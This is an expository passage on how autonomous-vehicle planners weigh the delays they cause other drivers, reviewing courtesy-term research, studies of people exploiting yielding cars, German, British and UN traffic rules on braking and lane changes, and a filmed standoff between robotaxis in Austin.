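Adding up the delays counts every second equally, whoever loses it. The joining driver gets in only if fewer than three cars are behind the robot car. On a busy road, that driver could wait while one group of cars after another goes past, because the total delay is lower each time if the main road goes first.

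A robot car that counts only the largest delay protects the worst-off driver but ignores how many others it delays. It would delay fifty drivers by 5 seconds each, 250 seconds in total, to spare one driver a 6-second delay.

A courtesy term that counts only the nearest driver needs the least prediction, but a few metres' difference in distance can reverse the car's decision. If the robot car starts to brake for the joining driver, the car behind closes up and may become the nearest, in which case the courtesy term favours speeding up again.

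Squaring the delays is a compromise that gives long waits more than proportional weight but still takes account of how many road users are delayed. With nine cars behind, the two options tie at 36, and with ten the robot car carries on.

Every delay in the table is relative to an undisturbed journey. With the carry-on comparison and clipping, the robot car wouldn't let the driver in under any of these rules, for the same reason that it went first in the right turn.

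### Courtesy to the car behind

A robot car affects the driver behind it even when nobody is merging. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a robot car that follows another vehicle and has a human driver behind it. The robot car minimises

$$C_R = \cos\varphi \sum_k (d^*_k - d_k)^2 + \sin\varphi \sum_k (v_L - v_{H,k})^2.$$

The first sum, the selfish part, compares the robot car's gap to the vehicle ahead, $d_k$, with its desired gap $d^*_k$, which is 5 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.2 seconds. The second sum is the courtesy term, the squared amount by which the follower's speed $v_{H,k}$ falls short of the speed limit $v_L$. Because of the squaring, one second at 4 m/s below the limit counts as much as four seconds at 2 m/s below it.

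The angle φ is the social value orientation, which Ozkan and Ma varied from 0° (egoistic) to 45° (prosocial). At 45°, the robot car incurs the same penalty for being 1 metre off its desired gap as for holding the follower 1 m/s below the limit.

The researchers predicted the follower's behaviour using a cost function learned from one person's driving in a simulator. This function penalises acceleration, braking and lost speed. The courtesy term includes only lost speed, so it rewards the robot car for sparing the follower some braking only if this also keeps the follower's speed up.

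| | Egoistic robot car | Prosocial robot car |
|---|---|---|
| Robot car's gap to the vehicle ahead | 23.28 m | 19.91 m |
| Robot car's time gap | 1.62 s | 1.29 s |
| Follower's gap to the robot car | 31.63 m | 15.34 m |
| Follower's time gap | 2.17 s | 1.08 s |

The follower's average gap halved. Ozkan and Ma treat shorter gaps as an improvement because more cars then fit on the road. They also suggest that people might come to trust an altruistic car and feel comfortable following it more closely. Later experiments would have to test this, because the simulated follower's preferences were fixed.

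Three more simulated cars, each using the Intelligent Driver Model, drove behind the follower. The courtesy term did not include them, but they also ended up closer together. When the vehicle in front repeated the speeds of five cars recorded on Interstate 80, the prosocial setting reduced the average gap in the whole line by 3.8 to 5.9 percent and the average time gap by 4.5 to 8.1 percent. Courtesy to one driver can therefore affect a whole queue, but these figures don't show whether the drivers further back arrived sooner or had a smoother journey.

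### When a merge needs several courteous cars

Sometimes one courteous car can't create enough room for another to merge. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train groups of four self-driving cars to help another vehicle join a simulated motorway with 20 human-driven cars. The self-driving cars shared what their sensors detected but not their intentions, and each chose its own actions.

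Their reward combines a car's own performance with the interests of other self-driving cars and of human drivers. For the human drivers, it adds up

$$\sum_k \frac{u_k}{\eta\, d_k^{\psi}}$$

where $u_k$ is a measure of how well driver $k$ is doing, such as their speed, $d_k$ is their distance from the self-driving car, and η and ψ are constants. The constant ψ sets how quickly concern fades with distance. At ψ = 0 everyone counts equally, and as ψ grows the nearest driver dominates.

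In the side-road example, suppose the joining driver is 10 metres from the robot car and the five cars behind are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 metres away. With ψ = 1 and each delay divided by distance, letting the driver in saves 6/10 = 0.6 and adds about 0.23 in delays, so the car lets the driver in. With a plain sum, it would carry on. A 2-second delay is just as long for a driver 100 metres back as for one 20 metres back, so the reasons for giving distant drivers less weight are mainly practical. Predictions become less reliable further away, and Toghi and colleagues point out that traffic contracts and expands, so one car's braking affects only a limited number of those behind. If the five delays shrank along the queue to 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 seconds, they would total 5, less than the 6 seconds saved, and even the plain sum would favour letting the driver in.

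The researchers tested the trained cars in 2,000 new situations. In a separate comparison, they made only one of the four cars altruistic.

| | One altruistic car | Group of altruistic cars |
|---|---|---|
| Failed merges | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Runs with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

In one successful merge, a "guide" car slowed down and changed lanes to open a space, while the other self-driving cars sped up to clear the road ahead. After the merge, the guide car changed lanes again to get past a slower vehicle.

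The difference between one car and a group is large, but Toghi and colleagues designed the situation so that no single car could make the merge possible. The result therefore shows that the group learned to coordinate, not that lone courteous cars usually fail. The crash figures add little because cars in the simulator cannot stop on the ramp, so a vehicle that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end and counts as both a failed merge and a crash. The reward also included a large bonus for a successful merge, and this bonus dominated the training. Without it, general concern for other drivers might not have produced the same manoeuvres.

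Toghi and colleagues also considered the objection that the guide car slows down everyone behind it for the sake of one vehicle. They found that both human drivers and self-driving cars travelled further on average than when the self-driving cars were egoistic, which suggests that the group as a whole gained. But the drivers with reason to object are the two or three directly behind the guide car, and they could still have lost out.

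The best results came from an angle between the two extremes. A purely altruistic car did worse than one whose objective also included its own progress. The researchers chose the angle by giving failed merges and crashes equal weight. Because the two nearly coincide, the angle mainly reflects how often merges failed.

### Charging each car for the delay it causes

A robot car can also inconvenience drivers it never meets, by choosing a route that adds to congestion. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave each self-driving car the reward

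$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\big(e_j - e_j^{-i}\big).$$

Here $e_i$ is the car's own travel time, $e_j$ is that of another vehicle, and $e_j^{-i}$ is what that vehicle's travel time would have been without car $i$. The sum $m_i$ is the car's marginal cost, the total delay it causes, and β is its weight. The absent-car comparison covers everybody on the road, including other self-driving cars, and has no clipping.

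Suppose one route takes a car 600 seconds and adds 300 seconds in total to other people's journeys, while another takes 620 seconds and adds 60. A selfish car picks the first. With β at 0.1, the weighted totals are 630 and 626 seconds, so the car picks the second. It prefers the second route whenever β is above about 0.083.

As with an unclipped courtesy term, the subtraction doesn't change which route is best if everyone else's routes stay the same. It helps because the cars learn by trial and error, and the difference separates each car's effect from everything else that happened that day.

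To find $e_j^{-i}$, the researchers removed each self-driving car in turn and ran the simulation again. They simulated 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, each with four possible routes. Human drivers first learned their routes over 300 simulated days. Some then switched to self-driving cars, which trained for 10,000 days before a 100-day test.

The results below are for traffic with 40 percent self-driving cars. Positive numbers mean shorter journeys than before the switch, and the ± figures are standard deviations across three runs.

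| Self-driving cars that pay for delay (β = 0.1) | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66 ± 0.19% | +3.74 ± 0.75% | +0.50 ± 0.41% |
| All | −1.06 ± 0.17% | +3.79 ± 0.71% | +0.88 ± 0.39% |
| Most influential 50% | −1.17 ± 0.18% | +3.78 ± 0.72% | +0.81 ± 0.39% |
| Most influential 40% | −1.25 ± 0.17% | +3.78 ± 0.73% | +0.76 ± 0.38% |
| Most influential 10% | −1.50 ± 0.19% | +3.78 ± 0.74% | +0.61 ± 0.40% |
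| Random 10% | −1.60 ± 0.18% | +3.75 ± 0.72% | +0.54 ± 0.39% |

Charging every self-driving car reduced the human drivers' loss by 0.6 percentage points, or about 7 seconds on a 20-minute journey. That is roughly three times the spread between runs, so the effect is probably real in this simulation. The self-driving cars gained 0.05 points, about half a second on the same journey, which is far smaller than their spread of about 0.7 points. Psarou and colleagues report that self-driving cars gained consistently across runs and in a second town, Provins in France, but with a gain this small it is safer to conclude that courtesy left these cars no worse off than that it helped them.

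Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 points, and left the self-driving cars 1.3 points worse off and traffic as a whole 0.5 points worse off. The overall loss is odd, because at β = 1 each car's reward would match the total travel time of all vehicles, so raising β towards 1 should improve the total if the cars optimise perfectly. But each car in the study learned independently while the others were also changing their routes. A larger β gives more weight to a sum over a thousand other journeys, which may have made the reward too noisy to learn from. The poor result at 0.2 may therefore be due more to a failure of learning than to a limit on how much courtesy can help.

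The simulated human drivers also could not adapt to the self-driving cars, because Psarou and colleagues stopped them learning when those cars arrived and then drew the drivers' routes from fixed probabilities. Real commuters whose journeys got longer would try other routes, which might reduce their delay or move the congestion elsewhere.

Charging every car required about 4.1 million extra simulations. To save computation, the researchers ranked cars by how much the total travel time varied with their choice of route, and charged only the most influential. Charging 40 percent of the cars kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and cut the extra computation by about 40 percent, even counting the 800,000 simulations needed for the ranking.

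It also benefited some self-driving cars more than others. When only the most influential 10 percent were courteous, those cars ended at −0.18 ± 0.70 percent, close to where they had started, while the selfish ones gained 4.21 ± 0.74 percent. When a random 10 percent were courteous, the gap was much smaller: the courteous cars gained 3.45 percent and the selfish ones 3.78 percent. Some of the larger gap may come from where the influential cars were travelling, because the researchers do not report how those same cars did when everyone was selfish. Still, a passenger who could choose would want to be in a selfish car.

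### Whether people take advantage of cars that yield

Other drivers can benefit from a courteous car without being courteous in return, and they may also learn to provoke its courtesy, which the best-response model leaves out. In the side-road example, a driver who edges out aggressively can make carrying on score worse in the robot car's objective. If the planner learns each driver's preferences from how they drive, someone who reacts strongly to every small disturbance will appear to mind more and get more room.

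In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested whether people exploit a self-driving car that yields. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play an online game with a one-lane bridge. A participant and a virtual self-driving car approached from opposite ends, and whichever started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Each of the 20 rounds paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross.

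In the control group, the car always backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. Of the 18 people in this group, 16 used this to take the car's right of way, all of them more than once. Many understood that this was unfair. Only 32 percent of the group called their own driving fair, compared with 91 percent who said this of the car's.

This is clear evidence that people will exploit a predictable car when they benefit from it and face no risk. On a real road, a driver who misjudges the car might crash, and other people can see what the driver is doing. Drivers also seldom get 20 attempts in a row to learn how one car behaves, though in a city with many identical self-driving cars they could learn from the whole fleet.

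Evidence from real traffic is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo self-driving cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. It measures the gap between the two vehicles as the driver crosses into the lane.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
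|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.90 km/h | 3.83 km/h |

The typical gap was 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo car, and most of the difference remained when the researchers compared cases at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). But the shortest gaps, which are the most dangerous, were less common in front of the Waymo car.

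Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and correctly judge that a shorter gap is safe. The researchers take the larger speed difference as support for exploitation, but it could equally support a more innocent explanation, since a driver who is pulling away needs less room. If the median cars kept their speeds, after two seconds the gap would grow to about 11.4 metres in front of the Waymo car and about 11.7 in front of the human driver, so the difference would almost disappear.

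The researchers also acknowledge that the recordings can't reveal what a driver intended, and that the Waymo car may make these cut-ins possible by leaving more room ahead. The data show that people treat the car differently, but not that they are taking advantage of its courtesy.

Research outside driving gives some reason for concern. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes studies in which people were more willing to exploit machine partners than human ones and felt less guilty about it. Across the wider literature, though, the review finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

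Neither the bridge game nor the Waymo data isolates the effect of courtesy. The virtual car backed off to avoid a collision, which a purely selfish car would also do. Setting λ to zero would not stop drivers from forcing their way in, because any car that avoids collisions will yield to a determined enough driver. A courtesy term also makes the car yield earlier, in situations where it could safely have gone first.

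### Making exploitation costly

Cooper and colleagues proposed that the self-driving car should punish bullying, within safe limits. Their method, Stackelberg punishment, chooses the leader's strategy $\pi_A$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \le \theta$$

where $V_A$ is the car's expected reward, $V_B$ is the human's and $M(\pi_A)$ is the human's best response. The car does as well as it can for itself while holding the human's reward to at most θ. In effect, it stops treating the other driver's loss as a cost and makes sure there is one.

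In the experimental group, the car began by following the right-of-way rules and avoiding collisions. If a participant bullied it, it switched to punishment for the next round and went back to cooperating once the participant behaved. With θ at 2 cents, the car punished the participant by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for about 18 seconds. In the simplified game the researchers used to calculate the strategy, the human earned about 12 cents by crossing first and about 10 by waiting for the car. A bully therefore gained 2 cents and then lost at least 8 in the next round.

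Of the 31 participants in this group who bullied the car at least once, 14 never did it again, but the other 17 did, so punishment did not eliminate bullying. In the control group, all 16 who bullied the car did it again (p = 0.0016). With punishment, the share of participants who called their own driving fair rose to 73 percent, and 85 percent still called the car's driving fair.

The car's horn may have caused part of the effect. The car honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout each round of punishment, but Cooper and colleagues didn't test the horn and the punishment separately. In their experience, people who didn't hear the horn didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. Comments in the exit survey suggest that the lost money mattered more than the horn.

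Punishment would be hard to use on real roads. It works by changing what a driver expects next time, but two cars that meet at a merge may never meet again. A fleet could recognise number plates and share a record of bad behaviour, but this would raise problems of privacy and mistaken identity. Blocking a road for 18 seconds also delays everybody queuing behind the bully. Five innocent drivers would lose 90 seconds in total, far more than the bully gained.

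*Cooperating with Machines* (2017) describes a less hostile approach, in which an algorithm established cooperation with people in five kinds of repeated game by choosing among several strategies and exchanging simple signals with its partner. The games did not involve driving, but the importance of signals fits what happened with the horn. Drivers might have less opportunity to test a self-driving car that made clear when it intended to give way and when it did not.

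Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that planners could keep at least 2 metres of extra room when a car in the next lane might cut in, and that regulators could consider whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour slightly to be harder to exploit. The extra room would make each cut-in safer but might invite more of them. Varied behaviour would make the car less predictable to considerate drivers too.

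A planner could also apply courtesy only when the other driver has done nothing to force it. A comparison case based on right of way would do this whenever the robot car has priority. The car would still brake to avoid a crash, but drivers would no longer get extra courtesy by pushing.

### Braking for one driver in front of another

When a self-driving car slows down to let somebody in, the driver behind has to slow down too, often without seeing why. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, argue that excessive caution exposes self-driving cars to aggressive drivers and makes the cars react in unexpected ways, which confuses people and causes accidents.

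The danger depends on how closely the driver behind is following and how fast they react. If the robot car slows by $\Delta v$ and the driver behind brakes just as hard after a reaction time $t_r$, the gap shrinks by

$$\Delta v \times t_r.$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time, the gap shrinks by 9 metres if the robot car slows to 8 m/s, and by 21 metres if it stops. Ozkan and Ma simulated an average gap of 31.63 metres behind an egoistic car, which would be enough to avoid a collision in both cases. The average gap behind their prosocial car was 15.34 metres, which improves traffic flow but would be too short to avoid a collision if the robot car stopped.

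People may already follow self-driving cars more closely. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment, a test with an instrumented vehicle and an analysis of Waymo recordings, which all found that people left shorter gaps in distance or time when driving behind a self-driving car. If these drivers rely on the car to brake smoothly and only when necessary, they won't expect it to stop suddenly for a courtesy they can't see.

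Adding the driver behind to the courtesy term would help but might still miss most of this risk. The planner of Sun and colleagues in effect models the other driver as reacting instantly, so if the driver behind brakes just as hard, the predicted gap doesn't shrink. The planner would count that driver's lost speed and discomfort but not the danger of a late reaction.

A separate safety rule is more dependable than a larger courtesy weight. The self-driving cars of Valiente and colleagues have a safety layer that removes high-risk actions before the car chooses among the rest. For yielding, such a rule could require that the driver behind still has at least 5 metres of room after a 1.5-second reaction time. Under this rule, with a gap of 15.34 metres, the self-driving car could slow by up to about 7 m/s to let somebody in, but it could not stop from 14 m/s.

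## Traffic law and deployed cars

A driver who makes other people brake without good reason may already be breaking the law. German and British law limit this kind of inconvenience in general terms. United Nations rules for automated lane changes set a numerical limit on how hard the driver behind may have to brake.

### Hindrance and inconvenience

Section 1(2) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2013), forbids people on the road to harm or endanger anyone else, or to hinder or annoy anyone more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Degener's *Die Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2024), an edition of the text in force since October 2024, has the same wording.

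The rule bans harm and danger outright but allows some hindrance. Planners make a similar distinction when they treat collision avoidance as a constraint and inconvenience as a penalty.

The word "unavoidable" is hard to interpret. In the earlier merge example, the other driver's cost is 9 if the robot car cuts in tightly, 5 if it leaves a larger gap and 3 if it merges behind. Read literally, the rule would forbid anything above 3, because the robot car could always wait. Drivers could then hardly ever join a busy road, so "the circumstances" presumably include the merging driver's own need to get somewhere. The rule doesn't specify how much delay that driver must accept to spare someone else, a trade-off that the courtesy weight λ sets.

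The same regulations also restrict excessive caution. Section 3(2) forbids driving so slowly without good reason that it obstructs the flow of traffic (official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz). A self-driving car with a very high λ could break this rule by driving very slowly along a main road in case someone wanted to join.

In Britain, it is an offence to drive without due care and attention, or without reasonable consideration for other people using the road. The second form applies only if the driving inconveniences those people. This is a little like clipping, since a driver who leaves everyone no worse off has not committed that form of the offence, however selfish their motives. Inconvenience is enough to trigger a courtesy term, but the offence also requires that the driver failed to show reasonable consideration.

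Designers of a planner need a more exact rule than a court does, because the planner has to choose an action before the car moves, while a court can decide what was reasonable or unavoidable after hearing what happened.

### How the United Nations limits braking

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment, including systems that change lane on a motorway after the driver switches on the indicator. The driver must keep hold of the steering wheel. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive on motorways without continuous input from the driver, who must be ready to take over. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* that the first version of Regulation 157 prohibited automated lane changes and limited speed to 60 km/h. The amended version permits lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

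Both regulations use the same test when another vehicle is approaching in the lane that the car wants to enter. The driver of that vehicle must be able to stay far enough back without braking harder than 3 m/s². "Far enough" means the distance that the car changing lane travels in one second. Regulation 79 turns this into a minimum gap at the start of the lane change:

$$S = (v_{rear} - v)\,t_B + \frac{(v_{rear} - v)^2}{2a} + v\,t_G.$$

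Here $v$ is the speed of the car changing lane and $v_{rear}$ is the speed of the approaching vehicle. The braking limit $a$ is 3 m/s², the delay before braking $t_B$ is 0.4 seconds and the remaining time gap $t_G$ is 1 second. The first term is how much the gap shrinks before the approaching driver brakes, the second is how much it shrinks while the driver slows to $v$, and the third is the gap that must remain.

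Suppose a robot car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) behind a lorry and wants to move into a lane where another driver is approaching at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). The difference is 8.3 m/s, so the minimum gap is

$$8.3 \times 0.4 + \frac{8.3^2}{2 \times 3} + 27.8 \times 1 \approx 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8 \approx 43 \text{ metres}.$$

At that gap, the other driver has to brake at 3 m/s² for almost three seconds and loses 30 km/h.

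Regulation 157 uses the 0.4-second delay only if the robot car has been moving sideways for at least a second before it starts to cross the lane marking, with the approaching vehicle fully in its sensors' view. This gives the other driver about 1.4 seconds from the first visible movement, since 0.4 seconds alone would seem very short for a human reaction. If these conditions are not met, the calculation uses a delay of 1.4 seconds from the start of the crossing, and the minimum gap in the example rises to 51 metres.

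The formula in Regulation 79 has a weakness on roads without a speed limit, because it treats any vehicle faster than 130 km/h as if it were travelling at 130. If the other driver in the example were approaching at 180 km/h, the formula would still give a minimum gap of 43 metres, and that driver would have to brake at about 7.3 m/s² just to avoid a collision. Without the cap, the minimum gap would be 119 metres. The cap is less dangerous than it would be in a car that drives itself, because a driver is supervising the lane change and can look in the mirror.

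Regulation 157 has no such cap for vehicles that the sensors have detected. If the sensors detect nothing, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car travelling at 100 km/h therefore needs a rear sensor range of at least 81 metres to change lane. At 80 km/h it needs 113 metres, because the difference in speed is larger.

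The regulation also limits how the car brakes during and after a lane change. It may not brake harder than 2 m/s² during the change. If the driver behind has too little room afterwards, the car may not increase its braking for at least two seconds. Both rules have exceptions, such as to avoid a collision. They address a case that the carry-on comparison can miss, in which a car cuts in and then treats its new position as normal.

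GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises a later amendment to Regulation 157. The amendment, since adopted, allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. The largest buses and lorries may move only into a lane that has a speed limit for every kind of vehicle. The summary includes no change to the braking limit.

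### A fixed limit compared with a weighted cost

In the motorway example, the other driver might be at various distances when the robot car is about to change lane. The table compares a car that follows only the braking limit with one that has only a courtesy term. For illustration, the courtesy term equals the braking that the other driver needs, in m/s², and λ is 2. Changing lane has no other cost, and staying behind the lorry has a selfish cost of either 3 or 10.

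| Gap | Braking needed | Limit only | Courtesy only, waiting costs 3 | Courtesy only, waiting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.9 m/s² | Wait | Wait | Change lane |
| 45 m | 2.5 m/s² | Change lane | Wait | Change lane |
| 60 m | 1.2 m/s² | Change lane | Change lane | Change lane |
| 100 m | 0.5 m/s² | Change lane | Change lane | Change lane |

The car with only a limit never makes the other driver brake at 3.9 m/s², however long it has been stuck. But it treats gaps of 45 and 100 metres as equally good, although the 45-metre gap makes the other driver brake five times as hard. The car with only a courtesy term distinguishes between them, but it will change lane with a gap of 40 metres if the penalty for waiting is high enough.

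A planner can combine a courtesy term with the limit in Regulation 157. The courteous car would then never take the 40-metre gap, and would take the 45-metre gap only when its objective penalised waiting heavily. Even below the limit, the regulation requires the car to aim not to make the approaching vehicle slow down, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent, as when overtaking. It doesn't define how much braking a given level of urgency justifies. A manufacturer could use a courtesy term to decide this, though the regulation doesn't require one.

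The limit is looser when the car has to bring itself to a safe stop because the driver fails to take over when asked or the system has a serious fault. The threshold for braking then rises to 3.7 m/s², and the car only has to "aim" to respect it. If the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane, the remaining time gap falls to half a second. The regulators decided in advance which emergencies justify a weaker limit, so the car still cannot weigh the limit against convenience.

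A great advantage of the fixed limit is that the planner needs only measured distances and speeds, not an estimate of the other driver's cost function. Two manufacturers can therefore calculate the same answer, and an approval authority can check it. With a courtesy term, the authority would also have to judge whether the model of the other driver was right.

This simple limit covers only the braking that the other driver needs to keep a one-second gap, and many drivers want more room. In an earlier example, a car travelling at 8.5 m/s merged 12 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 10 m/s. By the regulation's formula, a gap of 9.5 metres would be enough, and the driver would need to brake at only 0.4 m/s². The Intelligent Driver Model predicted braking of about 3.5 m/s², because the driver wanted a much longer gap. MOBIL has a higher limit than the regulation, about 4 m/s², but it would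 count this reaction because it applies the limit to the new follower's predicted braking.

The limit also doesn't depend on how long the braking lasts. If the robot car in the motorway example were travelling at 80 km/h instead of 100, the minimum gap would rise to 60 metres. At that gap the other driver would still brake at 3 m/s², but for 4.6 seconds, and would slow down by 50 km/h. Both lane changes only just meet the limit, although the other driver loses far more time and fuel in the second.

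Other drivers can exploit a fixed limit too. A driver 40 metres back at 110 km/h leaves enough room for the self-driving car to change lanes, because the minimum gap at that speed is 30 metres. If the driver speeds up to 130 km/h, the minimum gap rises to 43 metres and the car can no longer move over.

### What the limit does to traffic

Human drivers often leave less room when changing lanes than Regulation 157 requires of automated cars. Mattas and colleagues examined 7,832 lane changes in drone recordings of German motorways. In 43 percent of them, the gap was smaller than the regulation would have required.

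Automated cars might get stuck waiting for gaps that seldom appear. A 2020 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs raised this concern about Regulation 79. It argued that the regulation's formula ignores how the vehicles' movements change and so requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. The proposal would let manufacturers use their own formula, as long as they kept to the same safety principle.

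Mattas and colleagues tested the limit's effect by simulating the most congested of the recordings, which covered a 434-metre stretch of motorway over about 20 minutes. They varied the share of cars that followed the limit from 0 to 100 percent and ran each case 30 times. Traffic was less dense even at 20 percent. Average speed rose sharply as the share increased, while the average number of lane changes stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that fewer abrupt lane changes led to fewer waves of braking, which left larger gaps between cars.

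The simulation supports the idea that a rule protecting the driver behind can benefit traffic as a whole, including the cars that obey it. But the simulated drivers used a simple version of MOBIL without its politeness factor, so the limit replaced behaviour that gave no weight to the follower's braking. The benefit might be smaller if drivers already considered the people behind them. The simulation also covered only optional lane changes. A strict limit is most likely to cause trouble when a car's lane is about to end, because the car can't keep waiting for a better gap.

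The recordings are less conclusive. On crowded motorways, lanes where more than half of the lane changes broke the limit carried fewer vehicles per hour. Mattas and colleagues point out that abrupt lane changes may cause congestion, result from it, or both.

### Rules without a number

Some recent UN rules describe the required behaviour without setting a figure. UN Regulation No. 171, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The system must aim to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. When it suggests a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm, it must not propose one that would "knowingly" make other road users brake unreasonably or swerve.

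"Unreasonably" leaves the same question open as the German and British laws. "Knowingly" raises another, because what counts as knowing depends on the system's predictions. A strict reading would therefore require less of a system that predicts only one second ahead than of one that predicts further. A regulator could prevent this by specifying how far ahead the system has to predict.

Regulation 157 also protects drivers behind the automated car when it isn't changing lanes. If another vehicle cuts in front, the car must restore its following distance without braking harshly, unless there is an emergency. It must also avoid amplifying changes in the speed of the vehicle ahead, because each driver further back could otherwise have to brake harder than the one in front. A courtesy term for one driver would not necessarily prevent this amplification.

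An automated car approved under Regulation 157 must also obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. In Germany, these presumably include the duty not to hinder others more than is unavoidable. If so, a car could meet the 3 m/s² limit and still break this rule by making somebody brake unnecessarily.

### Three robotaxis in an Austin street

In October 2026, people in Austin, Texas, filmed driverless taxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla getting in one another's way. *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?"), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, describes the video, which shows a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Tesla and the Waymo car were heading in the same direction, but the Tesla was stuck behind a parked vehicle. The Waymo car had taken the middle of the road when the Zoox car arrived from the opposite direction.

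The Zoox car gradually reversed until a parked vehicle behind it blocked its way. The Waymo car kept moving towards the Zoox car, even though there seemed to be enough space to pass. The video ends before the cars get free.

*3 Austin Texas Cybercabs "Fight" for Position on Busy Street*, a short item on the website of radio station 610 KONA, dates the encounter to 25 October and links the heavy taxi traffic to that weekend's Formula 1 race. It relays claims from Instagram that the Waymo car moved "aggressively", apparently to make the Zoox car back up. Neither outlet quotes an explanation from any of the three companies, so the accounts of what the cars were trying to do are guesses by people who watched the video.

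The footage is compatible with several explanations:

- The Waymo car could have had a selfish cost and predicted that the Zoox car would keep reversing.
- It could have misunderstood the scene. One viewer quoted by World Journal suggested that it took the front of the Zoox car for the back and thought it was following a vehicle that was driving away.
- It could even have had a courtesy term. With clipping and the carry-on comparison, the term would be zero as long as continuing to creep forward left the Zoox car no worse off than before.

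The Zoox car's behaviour is no easier to interpret. It may have reversed as a courtesy, but a car with no courtesy term would also reverse to avoid a collision.

None of these cars had a human driver, so a planner that strictly followed Sun and colleagues' definition would give no weight to delaying another robotaxi unless its designers also counted passengers. Robotaxis could instead send each other requests to yield, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, but only if competing companies agreed on how to do so.

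Even many videos of a company's cars would not show how the company weighs other people's interests, because any weight inferred from recorded driving depends on which features the researchers choose. To find out whether a robotaxi's planner contains a courtesy term, an outsider would need the company's documents or a record of how the planner scored its options.

### What socially compliant driving still lacks

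People who meet in a narrow street often settle who goes first with a wave, a flash of the headlights or a small movement of the car. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, identify such implicit communication as one of the main research gaps. They searched four databases and selected 68 studies for detailed review from 1,327 separate records. By "socially compliant" they mean a car that behaves predictably and meets the expectations of the people around it, which include informal rules as well as the law.

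These studies use courtesy, social value orientation and the coordination tendency, all ideas from social psychology. Dong and colleagues note that the three have much in common and argue that the field needs more advanced models of how people interact. None of the three ideas covers how a car should signal that it is about to give way, or how it should recognize the same signal from someone else.

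More than half of the studies relied on simulation to train or test their methods. Only two dealt specifically with following another car, although a driver can inconvenience the person behind at any time. Dong and colleagues suggest that researchers may see no need to study car-following separately because it is already part of more complex manoeuvres.

The review also describes an online study by Joo and Kim, in which participants considered it more ethical for a car in an unavoidable crash to minimise total harm than to protect its own passengers. Yet they trusted the car that protected its passengers more and were more willing to pay extra for it. People may be more generous about courtesy, since far less is at stake in a few seconds' delay than in a crash. But the study suggests that manufacturers can't rely on customers to demand cars that consider others.

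Dong and colleagues found little research on how driving norms differ between places, and they call for cars that adapt to local expectations. Regulation 157 leaves some room for this, since its braking limit for ordinary lane changes applies only where no more specific traffic rule exists. But local habits can conflict with the law. A car that learned to change lanes like the drivers in the German recordings would break the UN limit in more than four out of ten cases.
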